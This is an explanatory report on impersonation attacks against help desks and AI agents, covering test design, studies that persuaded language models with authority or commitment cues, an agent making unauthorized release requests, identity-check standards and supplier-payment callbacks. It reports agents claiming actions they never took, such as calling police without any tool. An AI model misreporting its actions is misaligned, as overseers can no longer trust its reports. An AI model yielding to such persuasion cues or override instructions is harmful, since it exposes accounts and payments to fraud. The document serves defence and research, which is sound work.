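None of the studies of agents or people gave the same requests to both, so their rates can't show whether an agent is easier to deceive than the employee it replaces. Vendors still make the comparison. Meller, for example, contrasts GPT-4's near-perfect detection of phishing sites with a survey in which 61% of Americans had fallen for phishing at some point. But the survey counts anyone deceived at least once over years of messages, while GPT-4 was scored on each website separately.

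A company considering an agent for its night-time help desk could compare the agent with human help-desk workers. It would set up test accounts for fictional employees and have trained callers ask to add a new phone to those accounts. It would assign each request at random to a worker or the agent. Three things would have to be the same for the workers and the agent.

1. **The pretext.** The impostor tells the same story, knows the same facts about the employee and answers follow-up questions from the same brief. Both groups should work by text chat, or both by voice, because a phone call puts pressure on people that a written message does not.
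2. **The permissions.** Both have the same reset tool, staff directory, record of earlier requests and ability to call the employee back. If the software blocks a reset for the human worker, it must block it for the agent too.
3. **The definition of success.** The attack succeeds when the system's log shows that the impostor's phone is attached to the account. A promise to attach it does not count, and neither does a warning issued afterwards.

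The log matters particularly for agents because they sometimes report actions they have not taken. He and colleagues counted many such cases, including agents that claimed to have called the police without using any tool. Anyone scoring only the transcript would have credited those agents with taking a sensible precaution.

The company should run the comparison twice, first leaving the identity check to whoever handles the request, then using software that refuses a reset until the check is complete. The first run compares human judgment with the model's. In the second, both success rates should fall close to zero if the check is sound, and any remaining successes point to a fault in it. If Meta had tested its assistant this way, with addresses that did not match, it would probably have found the bug before the hackers did.

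The test has to mix genuine requests with false ones, and the results should include how many genuine requests each group refused or delayed. Otherwise, a group could score best just by refusing more often. The proportion of false requests should also be realistic, because human workers who know that half of today's callers are impostors will behave quite differently from workers who meet one impostor a month. An agent will probably also behave differently if its instructions mention a test. Staff would need to agree to occasional unannounced tests well in advance, so that agreeing does not put them on guard, as it may have done with the students at Irvine.

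A hundred false requests to each group would be a reasonable start. If the true success rates were 30% and 50%, a test of roughly that size would detect the difference about four times in five. Twenty pretexts with five attempts each would be better than one pretext used a hundred times, which would mostly measure how well that pretext works. A wording that deceives an agent once may deceive it nearly every time, whereas a hundred calls to a human help desk reach people with different habits. The analysis would need to treat attempts that share a pretext as related.

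The impostor's skill is the hardest thing to equalize when comparing people with AI agents. On one model, He and colleagues' handwritten attacks succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 31% for the best attacks that language models wrote from a short specification. Old phishing emails would make almost any current agent look safe, as they did for Tan and colleagues. Emails refined over many rounds against the agent, then sent unchanged to people, would bias the comparison in people's favor. A fair test gives impostors the same number of practice attempts against each group, lets them adapt, and counts only the attempts made after that practice.

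The test should measure success per campaign as well as per attempt, because criminals try again. An impostor with a 10% chance per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The test should therefore allow retries and give both groups the same record of previous failures.

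## What employees and language models share, and where they differ

Employees and language models both grant some improper requests more often when the request comes with a social cue, such as a title or a reminder of an earlier promise. But people also give in because they are tired or afraid of the boss, and neither reason has an obvious counterpart in a model. Models also react to some wording that an employee would probably find absurd. Experience with people is therefore only a partial guide to protecting an agent.

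### Why pretexts work on people

In the 1960s the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested nurses' deference to authority with a phone call much like those used in help-desk impersonation. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a stranger calling himself Dr. Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug. The label listed a maximum of 10 mg, and hospital rules forbade taking orders by phone. Dr. Smith was in a hurry and promised to sign the form later. Twenty-one nurses went to give the pills, which were actually sugar, before an observer stopped them. In a questionnaire describing the same situation, 31 of 33 other nurses and student nurses said they would refuse.

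That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how they would respond to a suspicious caller. Obeying phone orders was normal on the ward, whatever the rules said. The nurses who obeyed explained that doctors often gave orders this way and became seriously annoyed if a nurse didn't comply.

People don't always defer to authority, though. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. The researchers thought these nurses found it easier to defy the doctor because they knew the drug. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, instead attributes the result to the nurses being able to talk to colleagues. The researchers changed both conditions at once, so either explanation could be right.

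*Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace* (2018) analyzed nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees and found that authority cues made people more likely to click. The sample of employees is large, but the study compares only nine emails, which must have differed in other ways too.

Urgency seems to matter less than people commonly think. In an experiment in *Email fraud*, people under time pressure judged emails less accurately, but the effect was small. A heavy workload may do more harm than a single urgent message. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, explains that security is usually a secondary task and that busy people overlook things unrelated to their main task. It cites *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020), which matched hospital employees' survey answers to their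 actual clicks and found that those who felt overworked were more likely to click.

This matters for help desks because many judge workers by how quickly they close requests. Those workers have a reason to remove an obstacle instead of asking why it is there. Wanting to help has the same effect, as it did for some of the tax agency's employees. How much speed targets help impostors succeed is unknown, because these studies measured clicks on emails and not password resets.

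Tiredness is another popular explanation. Dark Reading reports on 20,144 test calls that the security firm Social-Engineer made over about three years. The callers reached a person 5,690 times and got at least the minimum information they wanted in 53% of those conversations. The success rate was 29% on Mondays and between 58% and 65% on the other weekdays. It rose during the day and peaked at 5 p.m.

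The callers guessed that people are fresh on Monday and worn down by Friday. The daily figures don't fit this well, because success more than doubled between Monday and Tuesday and then hardly changed. Fatigue fits the rise in success during the day better, although people about to go home may simply want to get off the phone. The calls were not a controlled experiment, so differences in targets or stories between days could also explain part of the pattern.

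### Which cues criminals use on the phone

For *How social engineers use persuasion principles during vishing attacks*, Jones, Armstrong and colleagues collected 86 real vishing calls from articles and videos and coded each for five groups of persuasion principles. Authority appeared in 95.3% of the calls, social proof (the sense that others approve or do the same) in 90.7%, distraction in 89.5%, and liking and similarity in 75.6%. Commitment and reciprocation, which cover earlier promises and returned favors, appeared in only 25.6%.

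Callers rarely claimed authority over the victim. They usually said they came from a reputable institution and were entitled to the information. They also rarely claimed to be in a hurry themselves, though some said the information was needed soon. Jones and colleagues suggest that an employee can quickly check a claim about the company's own hierarchy, and that a rushed caller makes people uneasy. The person who impersonated FACC's chief executive by email did claim authority over the victim, but also forbade her to check.

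The coders counted a principle as present if a call contained any one of several elements. For social proof, the most common element was a promise that complying would bring benefits, which is a loose use of the term. About three quarters of the calls targeted private individuals rather than organizations. Jones and colleagues measured how often criminals use each principle but did not test whether it works.

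### Persuasion experiments on language models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested similar persuasion principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it to do things it is supposed to refuse, such as insult the user, with and without a persuasive cue. Across 28,000 conversations, the cues raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

That model answered without reasoning first. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested three models that do reason: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked the models how to make regulated drugs. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

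| Principle | The cue | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | The person asking is family | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly ask the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The person asking is a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The person asking praises the model | 19% | 26% |
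| Reciprocity | The person asking has made an effort for the model | 24% | 31% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was flattering them, so they could recognize a tactic, but not reliably. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. The commitment figure needs particular care because the model in those conversations also had its own earlier helpful answer to continue from, while the comparison conversations contained no earlier question.

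These experiments test whether a model will break a rule for whoever is talking to it. An impostor at a help desk has an easier job, because the real employee could properly make the same request.

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested a task closer to agents' work. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, prepared a briefing that it had no permission to release. A second agent, whose identity was genuine, pressed it to request the release anyway. The model made the unauthorized request in all 60 trials with or without a claim of authority, so the claim had no room to increase the requests. Reminding the model of an earlier, limited agreement to help raised unauthorized requests from 26 of 60 to 58 of 60, although the permissions had not changed.

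This resembles a person honoring a promise, but two other explanations are possible. First, the reminder replaced a sentence in the comparison message that asked the model to review the proposal on its merits, and losing that sentence may account for some of the increase. Second, the model made the unauthorized request all 60 times when there had been no earlier conversation, so perhaps the agreement, which spelled out limits, had restrained the model and the reminder undid that restraint. Boots does not claim that the result shows a human-like drive for consistency.

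Other tests gave a different result for authority. The emails in which Tan and colleagues relied on it all failed. Commitment produced the largest increases in both persuasion experiments, but it is the principle that phone criminals use least. A list of warning signs compiled from fraud against people could therefore miss what works best on an agent.

### Similar behavior without a similar cause

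Meincke and colleagues call the models' responses "parahuman" and say they don't know exactly what causes them. Their best guess is that models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep promises, and that training on human feedback then rewards answers that seem polite and cooperative. If they are right, a model can obey as the nurse did without fearing an angry doctor.

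There is some evidence that employees and language models fall for impersonation for different reasons. He and colleagues repeated their Chinese-language attacks with the impostor also telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. The success rate rose from 18% to 69% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35% to 16% against Claude Opus 4.6, probably because the crude instruction made the model more cautious. An accounts clerk would presumably find the same instruction bizarre, and it probably wouldn't make the clerk nearly four times as likely to pay.

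The cause matters when a company tries to fix the problem. A director can reassure a clerk who is afraid to refuse, and the clerk may act differently for years. The same reassurance in an agent's instructions is one more piece of text that influences the model's output. It may fail, as the instruction to verify identities did in the Varonis tests, and the company has to test the agent to learn what effect it has.

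### Differences that matter for defense

An employee who has worked with the finance director for years may notice the wrong voice or an odd turn of phrase. Cat Murdock, one of the Social-Engineer callers, told Dark Reading that impersonating a specific person is among the hardest pretexts because "you have to really know that person." This familiarity protects a small office much better than a company the size of Marks and Spencer. An agent with access to the director's earlier messages could compare a new message with them, but a criminal inside the director's mailbox can read and imitate the same messages.

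Employees also remember a strange call from the day before, whereas an agent may start each session with no memory of the last, as the agent on Discord did. Memory alone isn't enough, because He et al. found that agents judged each payment separately even within one conversation. An impostor could begin with a fee of ¥50 and work up to ¥3,000 or more without the agent considering the total.

Fear of punishment can make an employee more or less likely to resist an impostor. An employee who expects trouble for breaking a rule has a reason to be careful, but the nurses in Hofling's study expected trouble for following one. Neither pressure applies to an agent, because a company can't discipline it and a caller can't threaten its career.

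An agent doesn't get tired, so a criminal gains no advantage from contacting it at 5 p.m. on a Friday, when an employee might be. But the people who supervise an agent go home, so an attack on a Saturday evening, like the one on TfL, would still make sense.

The remaining differences are in how consistently the target responds and how much effort each attempt takes. A caller whom one worker refuses can ring again and reach a more obliging one, whereas someone who tries an agent again normally gets the same model with the same instructions. But attempts on an agent take far less effort. Social-Engineer's professionals took about three years to make 20,144 calls, most of which never reached anyone, while Meincke and colleagues held 126,000 conversations for a single study.

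### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 attempts, it is over 99%. Cutting the success rate to 1% per attempt still leaves a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

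Attempts are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the next. This is roughly true of a help desk whose workers never discuss the calls they receive. It is false for colleagues who warn each other and for copies of one model, though the dependence takes a different form in each case. In the table, an average attempt has a 5% chance of success unless a warning lowers it.

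| Who receives 20 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who never compare notes | 64% | 1 |
| Workers who receive a warning after the fifth call, which cuts the rate to 1% | 33% | 0.4 |
| Copies of one model, all sent the same message, which deceives either every copy or none | 5% | 1 (usually none, but occasionally all 20) |
| Copies of one model, each sent a different message | 64% | 1, and the impostor can then reuse the message that worked |

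Warnings lower the odds that an attack succeeds only if they reach other people quickly. In the 15-month experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large company gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, somebody would probably report it in the first five minutes. Employees have no such button for phone calls, and few of the tax agency's employees contacted its security offices about the calls they received.

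People also differ in how likely they are to click, so an impostor who keeps writing to one careful employee will succeed less often than you would expect from the average click rate. The company's 14,733 participants each received eight simulated emails and clicked 6,680 times in all. Because some people clicked repeatedly, 32% clicked at least once, compared with the roughly 37% expected if everyone had been equally likely to click.

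With copies of one model, the result depends on whether the impostor varies the message. Repeating a message that failed gains him little, so the formula overstates his chances. If he varies it until something works, he can send the successful version to every copy, including any the company has assigned to approve the first copy's work. Such failures can be uniform. In the Boots experiment, the model always chose the most likely next word, and without approval it made the unauthorized request in all 60 trials across two tasks. Companies usually allow some randomness, so their copies would behave less uniformly.

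If a company's agent runs on a model that anyone can rent or download, an impostor can practice on his own copy, where the company won't see the failed attempts that might have warned it. His copy won't have the company's instructions or tools, so some of what he learns won't transfer. But the recipe that Tan and colleagues derived from one set of agents also worked on several others.

Because the copies of a model are identical, a company that discovers an attack can change or switch off all of them at once, as Meta did with its assistant, whereas a warning to staff reaches some people late and others not at all. But employees can warn each other about suspicious requests, while a copy of a model has no information about earlier attempts on other copies unless someone has built a shared record of refused requests.

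## Checking identity before restoring access

A person asking a help desk for a reset lacks the usual proof that they own the account, so the help desk has to check another way. It can ask for facts the owner should know, ask a manager, trust a familiar voice or face, send a code, require a security key or inspect an identity document. An impostor needs very different things to pass each check, and only some of the checks still work when an AI agent handles the request.

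### The recovery route sets the strength of the account

Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a company's login page and a 1 in 3 chance of persuading its help desk to reset the login. He will phone the help desk, so his chance of getting into the account is about 1 in 3, even if the company makes the login page ten times harder to get past.

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) warned that callers to American hospitals' help desks had used stolen personal details to answer security questions, then asked for a password reset and enrolled a new phone, often one with a local area code. The association noted that this defeats even "phishing-resistant" MFA, which a fake login page cannot relay.

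The login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) identifies the replacement of lost authenticators as the weak point in many login systems. Part of the reason is that call centers are expensive, so organizations save money by using less secure backup methods. NIST's remedy is that nobody should be able to use one factor to obtain a factor of a different kind. For example, a password must not be enough to get a new list of backup codes. Clorox's help desk gave both factors to a caller who had neither.

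Help desks need to treat two requests differently even though they sound alike on the phone. An employee who has forgotten her password but still has another working authenticator can use it to prove who she is, and NIST doesn't count this as account recovery. An employee who has lost what she needs to log in will find it much harder to prove who she is. NIST therefore tells organizations to encourage everyone to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that someone who loses one can often use the other to prove who they are.

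### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What passing it proves | What an impostor needs | If the real user cannot pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person | The caller knows the facts | The same facts, often from a data breach or a networking site | The worker often tries an easier question |
| A manager vouches | The manager believes the request is genuine | To deceive the manager or pose as the manager | The user waits for the manager or a substitute |
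| A familiar voice or face | The caller sounds or looks like the employee | An imitation, or a worker who has never met the employee | The worker needs some other check |
| A code sent to a registered device | The caller can obtain messages sent to that device | The device, control of its phone number, or an employee who reads out the code | The user needs a second device or a saved code |
| A passkey or hardware key | The caller controls a device holding the account's secret key | The device and usually its PIN or fingerprint | The user needs a second key or full account recovery |
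| An identity document, on video or in person | The caller resembles the photo on a document in the employee's name | A convincing document, plus a resemblance or a faked video | The user travels to an office or waits |

Knowledge-based authentication, which tests whether a caller knows facts about the employee, is the weakest check because those facts are rarely secret. HHS, the US health department, described a caller who gave a help desk the last four digits of an employee's Social Security number, the employee's corporate ID number and other personal details. The caller said their phone was broken, and the help desk enrolled a new phone. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, tells help desks to reject any request that rests only on an employee ID, a Social Security number or a manager's name. The criminals Mandiant tracks already have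 this information from earlier breaches.

Impostors can also find out in advance what the help desk will ask. According to the FBI and CISA, Scattered Spider makes its early calls only to learn which steps a password reset requires. The callers then collect the details they need and phone again. An AI agent may well explain its procedure to anyone who asks. A check is therefore useful only if it still works against someone who knows it is coming, and a list of questions does not, because an impostor can collect the answers beforehand.

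Telling callers which answers they got wrong helps impostors. NIST's rules for identity proofing (establishing who someone is before giving them an account) require organizations to keep failed applicants from working out which of their details were correct. A help desk could do the same by asking all its questions before saying whether the caller has passed.

A person listening to a caller can sometimes notice more than the answers. Mandiant noticed that callers who gave correct details often asked the worker to repeat the question and paused for a long time before answering, probably while they looked through notes. An attentive worker might become suspicious if a caller needs a minute to recall their own employee number. An agent in a text chat receives only the answer, and a slow reply is normal there.

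**A manager vouches.** A manager's approval is only as reliable as the manager's reason for believing the request. If the impostor has already emailed the manager about a lost phone, the manager may approve in good faith, as managers at the US tax agency did when employees asked them about a suspicious call. The help desk also has to contact the manager directly, because a caller can easily supply a false approval.

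NIST has a more formal version of vouching, in which a user names trusted contacts in advance. If the user gets locked out, the system sends one of them a code to pass on and allows an extra 24 hours for the contact to reach the user. Software checks the code, so the help desk doesn't have to judge whether a manager sounded sure. But an impostor who deceives the contact can still get the code.

NIST forbids automated systems from verifying identity by voice. It allows automated face comparison only together with a physical authenticator, and requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. That rate comes from tests with people who aren't trying to imitate anyone, so it gives little indication of how the system would handle a deliberate fake. NIST also points out that faces and voices aren't secrets, because anyone can photograph a person or find a recording. The same objections apply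 to a help-desk worker who thinks she recognizes a caller's voice, though NIST's rules don't cover her. Arup's employee recognized several colleagues on a video call, but all of them were fakes.

A code sent to a registered device is a better check because an impostor can't look it up. The code has to be unpredictable, short-lived and hard to guess through repeated attempts. NIST requires at least six random digits, makes codes sent by text message or voice call expire after ten minutes, and limits consecutive wrong attempts to 100. Six digits allow a million combinations, so someone who uses all 100 attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. The limit on attempts matters more with an AI agent because repeated attempts take so little effort.

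The impostor's better options are to take over the phone number with a SIM swap or persuade the employee to read the code out. NIST therefore classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted". An organization may use them for login only if it accepts the risk, offers an alternative and plans for when they are no longer acceptable. NIST has also stopped accepting a related method, in which users compare two codes and press "approve", because people who received repeated requests sometimes approved one to make them stop. Users must now transfer the code, which they can't do by absent-mindedly pressing a button.

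Employees often call the help desk because they have lost the phone they need to get a code. They can instead use a second registered device, if they have one, or a recovery code, which is a long random code they received when they opened the account and keep on paper.

**A passkey or hardware key** uses a secret cryptographic key instead of a code that someone could read out. The website sends a random number, the device signs it with the key for that website's exact address, and the website checks the signature. On a lookalike site, the device finds no key that matches the address, so even a user who is fooled has nothing useful to give the criminal. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works without relying on the user's vigilance, so a passkey or hardware key enforces a check on the employee's side of the conversation.

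An impostor would have to steal the device and usually get past its PIN or fingerprint reader. Some passkeys sync to a user's other devices through a cloud account, which then needs equally good protection. If an employee loses her only key, her account is no safer than the proof of identity the help desk accepts instead.

An employee who has lost every other way to prove their identity can still show an identity document, on video or in person. Mandiant recommends a strict version of this check during periods of heightened risk. The caller holds a government ID next to their face on a live video call, and the help-desk worker compares the two and checks the name against company records. The worker also gets approval from the employee's known manager and never resets a password without calling the employee back on a known number. If a video call isn't possible, the employee may have to come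 in person.

A document shown on video arguably ranks below a hardware key. The worker has to judge whether the card is genuine and the face matches, and a criminal may feed software-generated video into the call instead of camera footage. The 2025 revision of NIST's *SP 800-63 Digital Identity Guidelines* added controls against such "injection attacks" and forged media. In person, the impostor has to bring a convincing document and a matching face to a place with guards and cameras, which few criminals working from another country will attempt.

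An employer can at least offer this option, but an online service with no offices may have to choose between a weak recovery route and none. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, gives the example of a Reddit user who loses the password, the MFA devices and the backup codes, and so loses the account for good. That risk may be acceptable for a social media account, but a company can't permanently lock out an employee because she lost her phone.

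### What official guidance requires

NIST has the most exact rules. Its standard is written for US federal agencies, though any company can adopt it. To recover an account that uses two-factor login, the user must do one of the following:

1. Present two recovery codes obtained by different methods. One might be a saved code and the other a code sent to an address on file or to a trusted contact.
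2. Present one recovery code and also log in with one factor that still works, such as a password.
3. Repeat the identity proofing, if the organization did it when the account was opened.

An employee who has lost her phone but remembers her password can therefore enter the password and a recovery code from the sheet in her desk. The impostor who answered the Co-op's security questions would have met none of the three conditions.

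NIST also lets an organization add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with a support representative, if it analyzes the risk and documents the decision. That could again expose accounts to these callers. But the three conditions, read strictly, don't allow such a method for a two-factor account.

Guidance written in response to the attacks is much vaguer. In their advisory on Scattered Spider, the FBI and CISA recommend phishing-resistant MFA, training against vishing and monitoring for risky logins. These measures are worthwhile, but the agencies give no rule for verifying a caller before a reset, and phishing-resistant MFA doesn't help if the help desk will enroll the caller's device.

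The American advisory refers readers to *Incidents impacting retailers*, a blog post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 4 May 2025 after the attacks on British retailers. In it, Ellison and Whitehouse advise organizations to review how the help desk authenticates staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with escalated privileges. They identify the right problem but don't name a method of authentication. They say the NCSC also gave retailers more specific guidance, so the sector may have received better advice than the public did.

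*Attack on the helpdesk*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends clear criteria for what the help desk needs before a reset, including what to do if the caller cannot meet them. Without a set procedure, the worker has to improvise while a distressed caller waits, and some callers play a recording of a crying baby to create that pressure. The guidance also asks staff to "remain wary", which relies on their judgment.

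Privileged accounts need the strictest rule. According to The Stack, Mandiant advises blocking phone-based password resets for these accounts and requiring an in-person or similarly strong check. Staff should treat any password reset on the most powerful accounts as a critical incident until someone shows otherwise.

### Procedures that staff did not follow

Even when criteria are clear, organizations need a way to make staff apply them. The IRS, the US tax agency, had procedures for authenticating callers to its telephone lines for businesses and tax advisers. TIGTA's *Authenticating Callers' Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines* (2025) describes how criminals got past these procedures and used what they learned to claim refunds on false employment tax returns.

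TIGTA's investigators found more than $93 million in fraudulent refund checks issued to 20 businesses. They stopped payment on most of the checks, but the government lost at least $2.7 million. A separate analysis found about $56 million in possibly fraudulent checks linked to 150 employer numbers. The two totals come from different searches and may overlap, so adding them could count some checks twice.

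IRS representatives were supposed to consult a software tool that warns of suspected identity theft on an account. If it gave a warning, they had to do further research, including reading the notes from earlier calls. TIGTA examined those notes and found that representatives had recorded the criminals' first requests. Representatives who took later calls and failed to read the notes released information that aided the fraud. The agency already had the evidence, but its software evidently let representatives continue without reading it.

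TIGTA recommended educating representatives about the scheme and requiring them to authenticate callers properly. The IRS agreed, made a course mandatory and sent staff a reminder of the rules. This seems a weak remedy by itself, since staff already had rules they weren't following. TIGTA also hoped that an executive order about to end most paper refund checks would help. The IRS had also given representatives on the line for tax advisers a new tool for verifying an adviser's identity during the call.

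An AI agent might do better with the notes than a busy representative, because software can insert them into its input on every call and reading them takes almost no time. The agent would still have to draw the right conclusion from them. Locking the account after a suspicious request would be safer, because neither a representative nor an agent could then release anything until the investigation ended.

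### Taking the reset out of the help desk's hands

Okta, whose login software several of these criminals have abused, advises companies to limit what a deceived help-desk worker can do. Diallo (2025), in *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, describes criminals who posed as employees, had the employees' passwords reset, enrolled their own MFA methods and then changed the bank details in the payroll system. Diallo recommends that front-line workers have no permission to reset passwords or MFA, and that they be able to issue only a temporary access code after verifying a caller.

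The temporary code can expire quickly, require another authenticator alongside it and work only from certain devices or locations. The company can also exclude administrators and other valuable targets from receiving one. The worker still decides whether the caller has passed the identity check, so an impostor can still persuade the worker to issue a code. But he can do much less with it, particularly if it works only on a company laptop that he doesn't have.

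TechRadar's *Avoiding service desk exploitation* goes further and recommends that employees reset their own passwords through an automated service. Help-desk workers who can't perform resets are harder to exploit. But the change helps only if the automated service requires good proof of identity, as the takeovers through Meta's support assistant showed.

### The same request with two reset functions

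Judging defenses by the three questions (what fact the defense checks, who or what enforces it, and whether someone must notice a problem) puts them in a different order from ranking them by strength. Software can require correct answers to security questions every time, but those answers show only that someone knows them. A worker who compares a face with a passport has much better evidence of identity, but she must enforce the check herself and notice a poor match. Codes and keys do well on all three questions, provided that the reset tool will not run without them.

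Suppose an impostor writes to a company's help-desk agent, claiming to be Elena Marsh, an employee in accounts. He says he has a new phone, needs it added to the account before a payroll deadline and can't reach his manager. He knows Elena's employee number, her manager's name and the office where she works.

In the first design, the agent has a reset function that needs only an employee's name and the new phone's details. The company's instructions require the agent to verify identity first. The agent may ask for the employee number, accept it and attach the phone to the account, or it may refuse. The result depends on how the model responds to what the impostor writes, and he can try again with a different story.

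In the second design, the function also requires proof from a device already registered to the account. It works in four steps:

1. The agent passes on Elena's name and the details of the new phone.
2. The function looks up her registered device in the company's own records and sends it a code for this one change.
3. The person making the request enters the code.
4. The function attaches the new phone if the code is correct and still valid. Otherwise it does nothing and counts a failed attempt.

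| What happens | Function the agent can call freely | Function that demands proof |
|---|---|---|
| The impostor knows Elena's details | The agent may attach his phone | He has no code, so nothing changes |
| The agent believes his story completely | It attaches his phone | It asks for the reset, and the function refuses |
| He asks for the code at a new number | Not needed | The function uses only the device on record |
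| He phones Elena and she reads him the code | Not needed | The function attaches his phone |
| The real Elena still has her registered device | She gets the reset if the agent believes her | She enters the code and gets the reset |
| The real Elena has lost her only device | She gets the reset if the agent believes her | The function refuses, and she needs another route |

The second design protects the account because the agent's belief doesn't affect the result. It would protect a human worker in the same way. It also lets the agent be helpful to everyone, since an impostor gains nothing from a polite reply.

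The protection depends on details that a hurried developer could get wrong. If the function accepted a phone number from the conversation, the impostor would supply his own. If the agent had a separate tool for updating contact details, he could change Elena's number and then request the reset. NIST addresses this risk by treating a change to a registered phone number as adding a new authenticator, which requires the same proof. If the function sent its codes to a mailbox that the agent can read, the agent could find the code and enter it for him.

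Replacing the code with a passkey would deal with the impostor who phones Elena, because she would have no code to read out. The company could protect a manager's approval in a similar way by having the function send the request to the manager on record and wait for an authenticated answer. It can't do this with a worker's sense that the caller sounds wrong. A voice agent that first converts speech to text loses the sound of the caller's voice, and a model that compares voices or faces is performing a biometric check, which can make errors and be fooled by fakes.

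The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to design for. Elena could enter her password and a saved recovery code, or show her passport at the office, where someone would record the check in a system the function can read. If the agent instead transfers anyone without a device to a night-shift worker who can reset any account, the impostor only has to say he has lost his phone.

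## Confirming a request through a second channel

A company can send a code to an employee's registered phone, but it usually has no registered device for a supplier that writes to say it has changed banks. Accounts departments can confirm such a change with a callback, a phone call to the supplier on a number they already have. The call takes a few minutes, and its value depends almost entirely on using that number rather than one supplied with the request.

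### The callback, step by step

1. The clerk stops and leaves the old bank details in place. The criminal needs the payment to go out before anyone talks to the real supplier, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse.
2. The clerk looks up the supplier's phone number in the company's own records, because whoever wrote the email also chose every number and link in it. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), the company must have stored and independently confirmed the contact beforehand.
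3. The clerk makes the call and doesn't accept an incoming one instead. The bank J.P. Morgan warns that a criminal who has taken over a supplier's email may know that a callback is due and phone first.
4. The clerk asks the person responsible for the change to state the new account details. Reading them out and asking for a yes confirms nothing, as Trustpair's *What Are Call Back Procedures?*, a page from a company that sells payment checks, points out. The supplier may really have changed banks, while the criminal altered only the account number.
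5. The clerk writes down when the call took place, which number it went to, where that number came from, who answered and what they said. Trustpair recommends doing this before anyone approves the change. A colleague can then check that the call happened.

A callback checks whether a known contact at the supplier gives the same account details as the email. It depends on the clerk's suspicion only if the clerk is told to call just when a request seems doubtful. The FBI (2024) recommends a second channel for verifying requests to change account information, and does not limit this to odd-looking ones. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Protect Vendor Payments* tells state departments to verify in person or by phone, even if the message looks routine. But the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from France's payment-security body, the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, asks banks to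 remind customers to call back "in case of doubt". A customer who follows that advice would not call about a fraudulent email that looks genuine.

### How callbacks fail

Wells Fargo's video *Business email compromise* describes an accounts employee at a client company who received an email with new bank details from what looked like a known supplier. To save time on a busy day, he checked the details by calling the number the sender had given in the email. The next day his team sent $620,000 to the new account.

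Inoteq, an Australian company, came closer to confirming a request properly. The law firm Bartier Perry reports that Mobius Group had invoiced Inoteq about A$235,000 for electrical work in 2022 when a criminal used Mobius's own email account to send new bank details. An Inoteq employee phoned Mobius to check, but the line was too poor to hear the answer. A&O Shearman's *Business email compromise and invoice fraud* recounts that the employee then emailed for confirmation instead of calling again, and the criminal promptly replied with a fake letterhead attached. The judge thought the first call prudent and the lack of a second "astonishing". Holding Redlich's *Be scam aware* (2025) reports that the court ordered Inoteq to pay Mobius more than A$190,000, on top of what it had sent to the criminal.

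A call to the right company can still fail to expose a fraudulent request. In one of J.P. Morgan's illustrative scenarios, an employee calls a supplier's accounting department, which refers the question to its finance chief's email. The criminal controls that mailbox and approves the requested change.

The phone number in the company's records may be false. A criminal may first ask the company to update a supplier's number, wait, and only then send new bank details. J.P. Morgan therefore advises companies never to update contact information in response to an incoming call. The company should confirm a new number by calling the old one. A criminal can also hijack a genuine number through a SIM swap and answer the company's call. SIM swaps affect only mobile numbers, so calling a landline or a second contact gives some protection.

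A video call doesn't confirm a request if the person who sent the request also arranged the call, as happened at Arup. An employee who instead calls the executive at the number listed in the company directory doesn't have to judge whether a face on the screen is real.

Often nobody calls to confirm the request. In an article published by SCCE, an association for compliance professionals, a fraud investigator says a missing callback is the most common finding. Some companies have no rule requiring a callback, and others require one only for new suppliers. An investigator sees only the frauds that succeeded, so this doesn't show how many frauds callbacks stop. But it suggests that many companies leave the call to the employee's discretion, and a busy employee may skip it.

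### Comparing the payee's name with the account

Someone posing as a supplier's employee emailed officials in Baltimore for about four months before switching the supplier's bank account. The impostor gave them voided checks and the company's tax number, and the staff broke no city policy. The Baltimore Banner reports that the city then sent two payments, of $803,000 and $721,000. The receiving bank flagged the fraud because the supplier's name did not match the account holder's. This led to the reversal of the second payment, but the city had not recovered the first.

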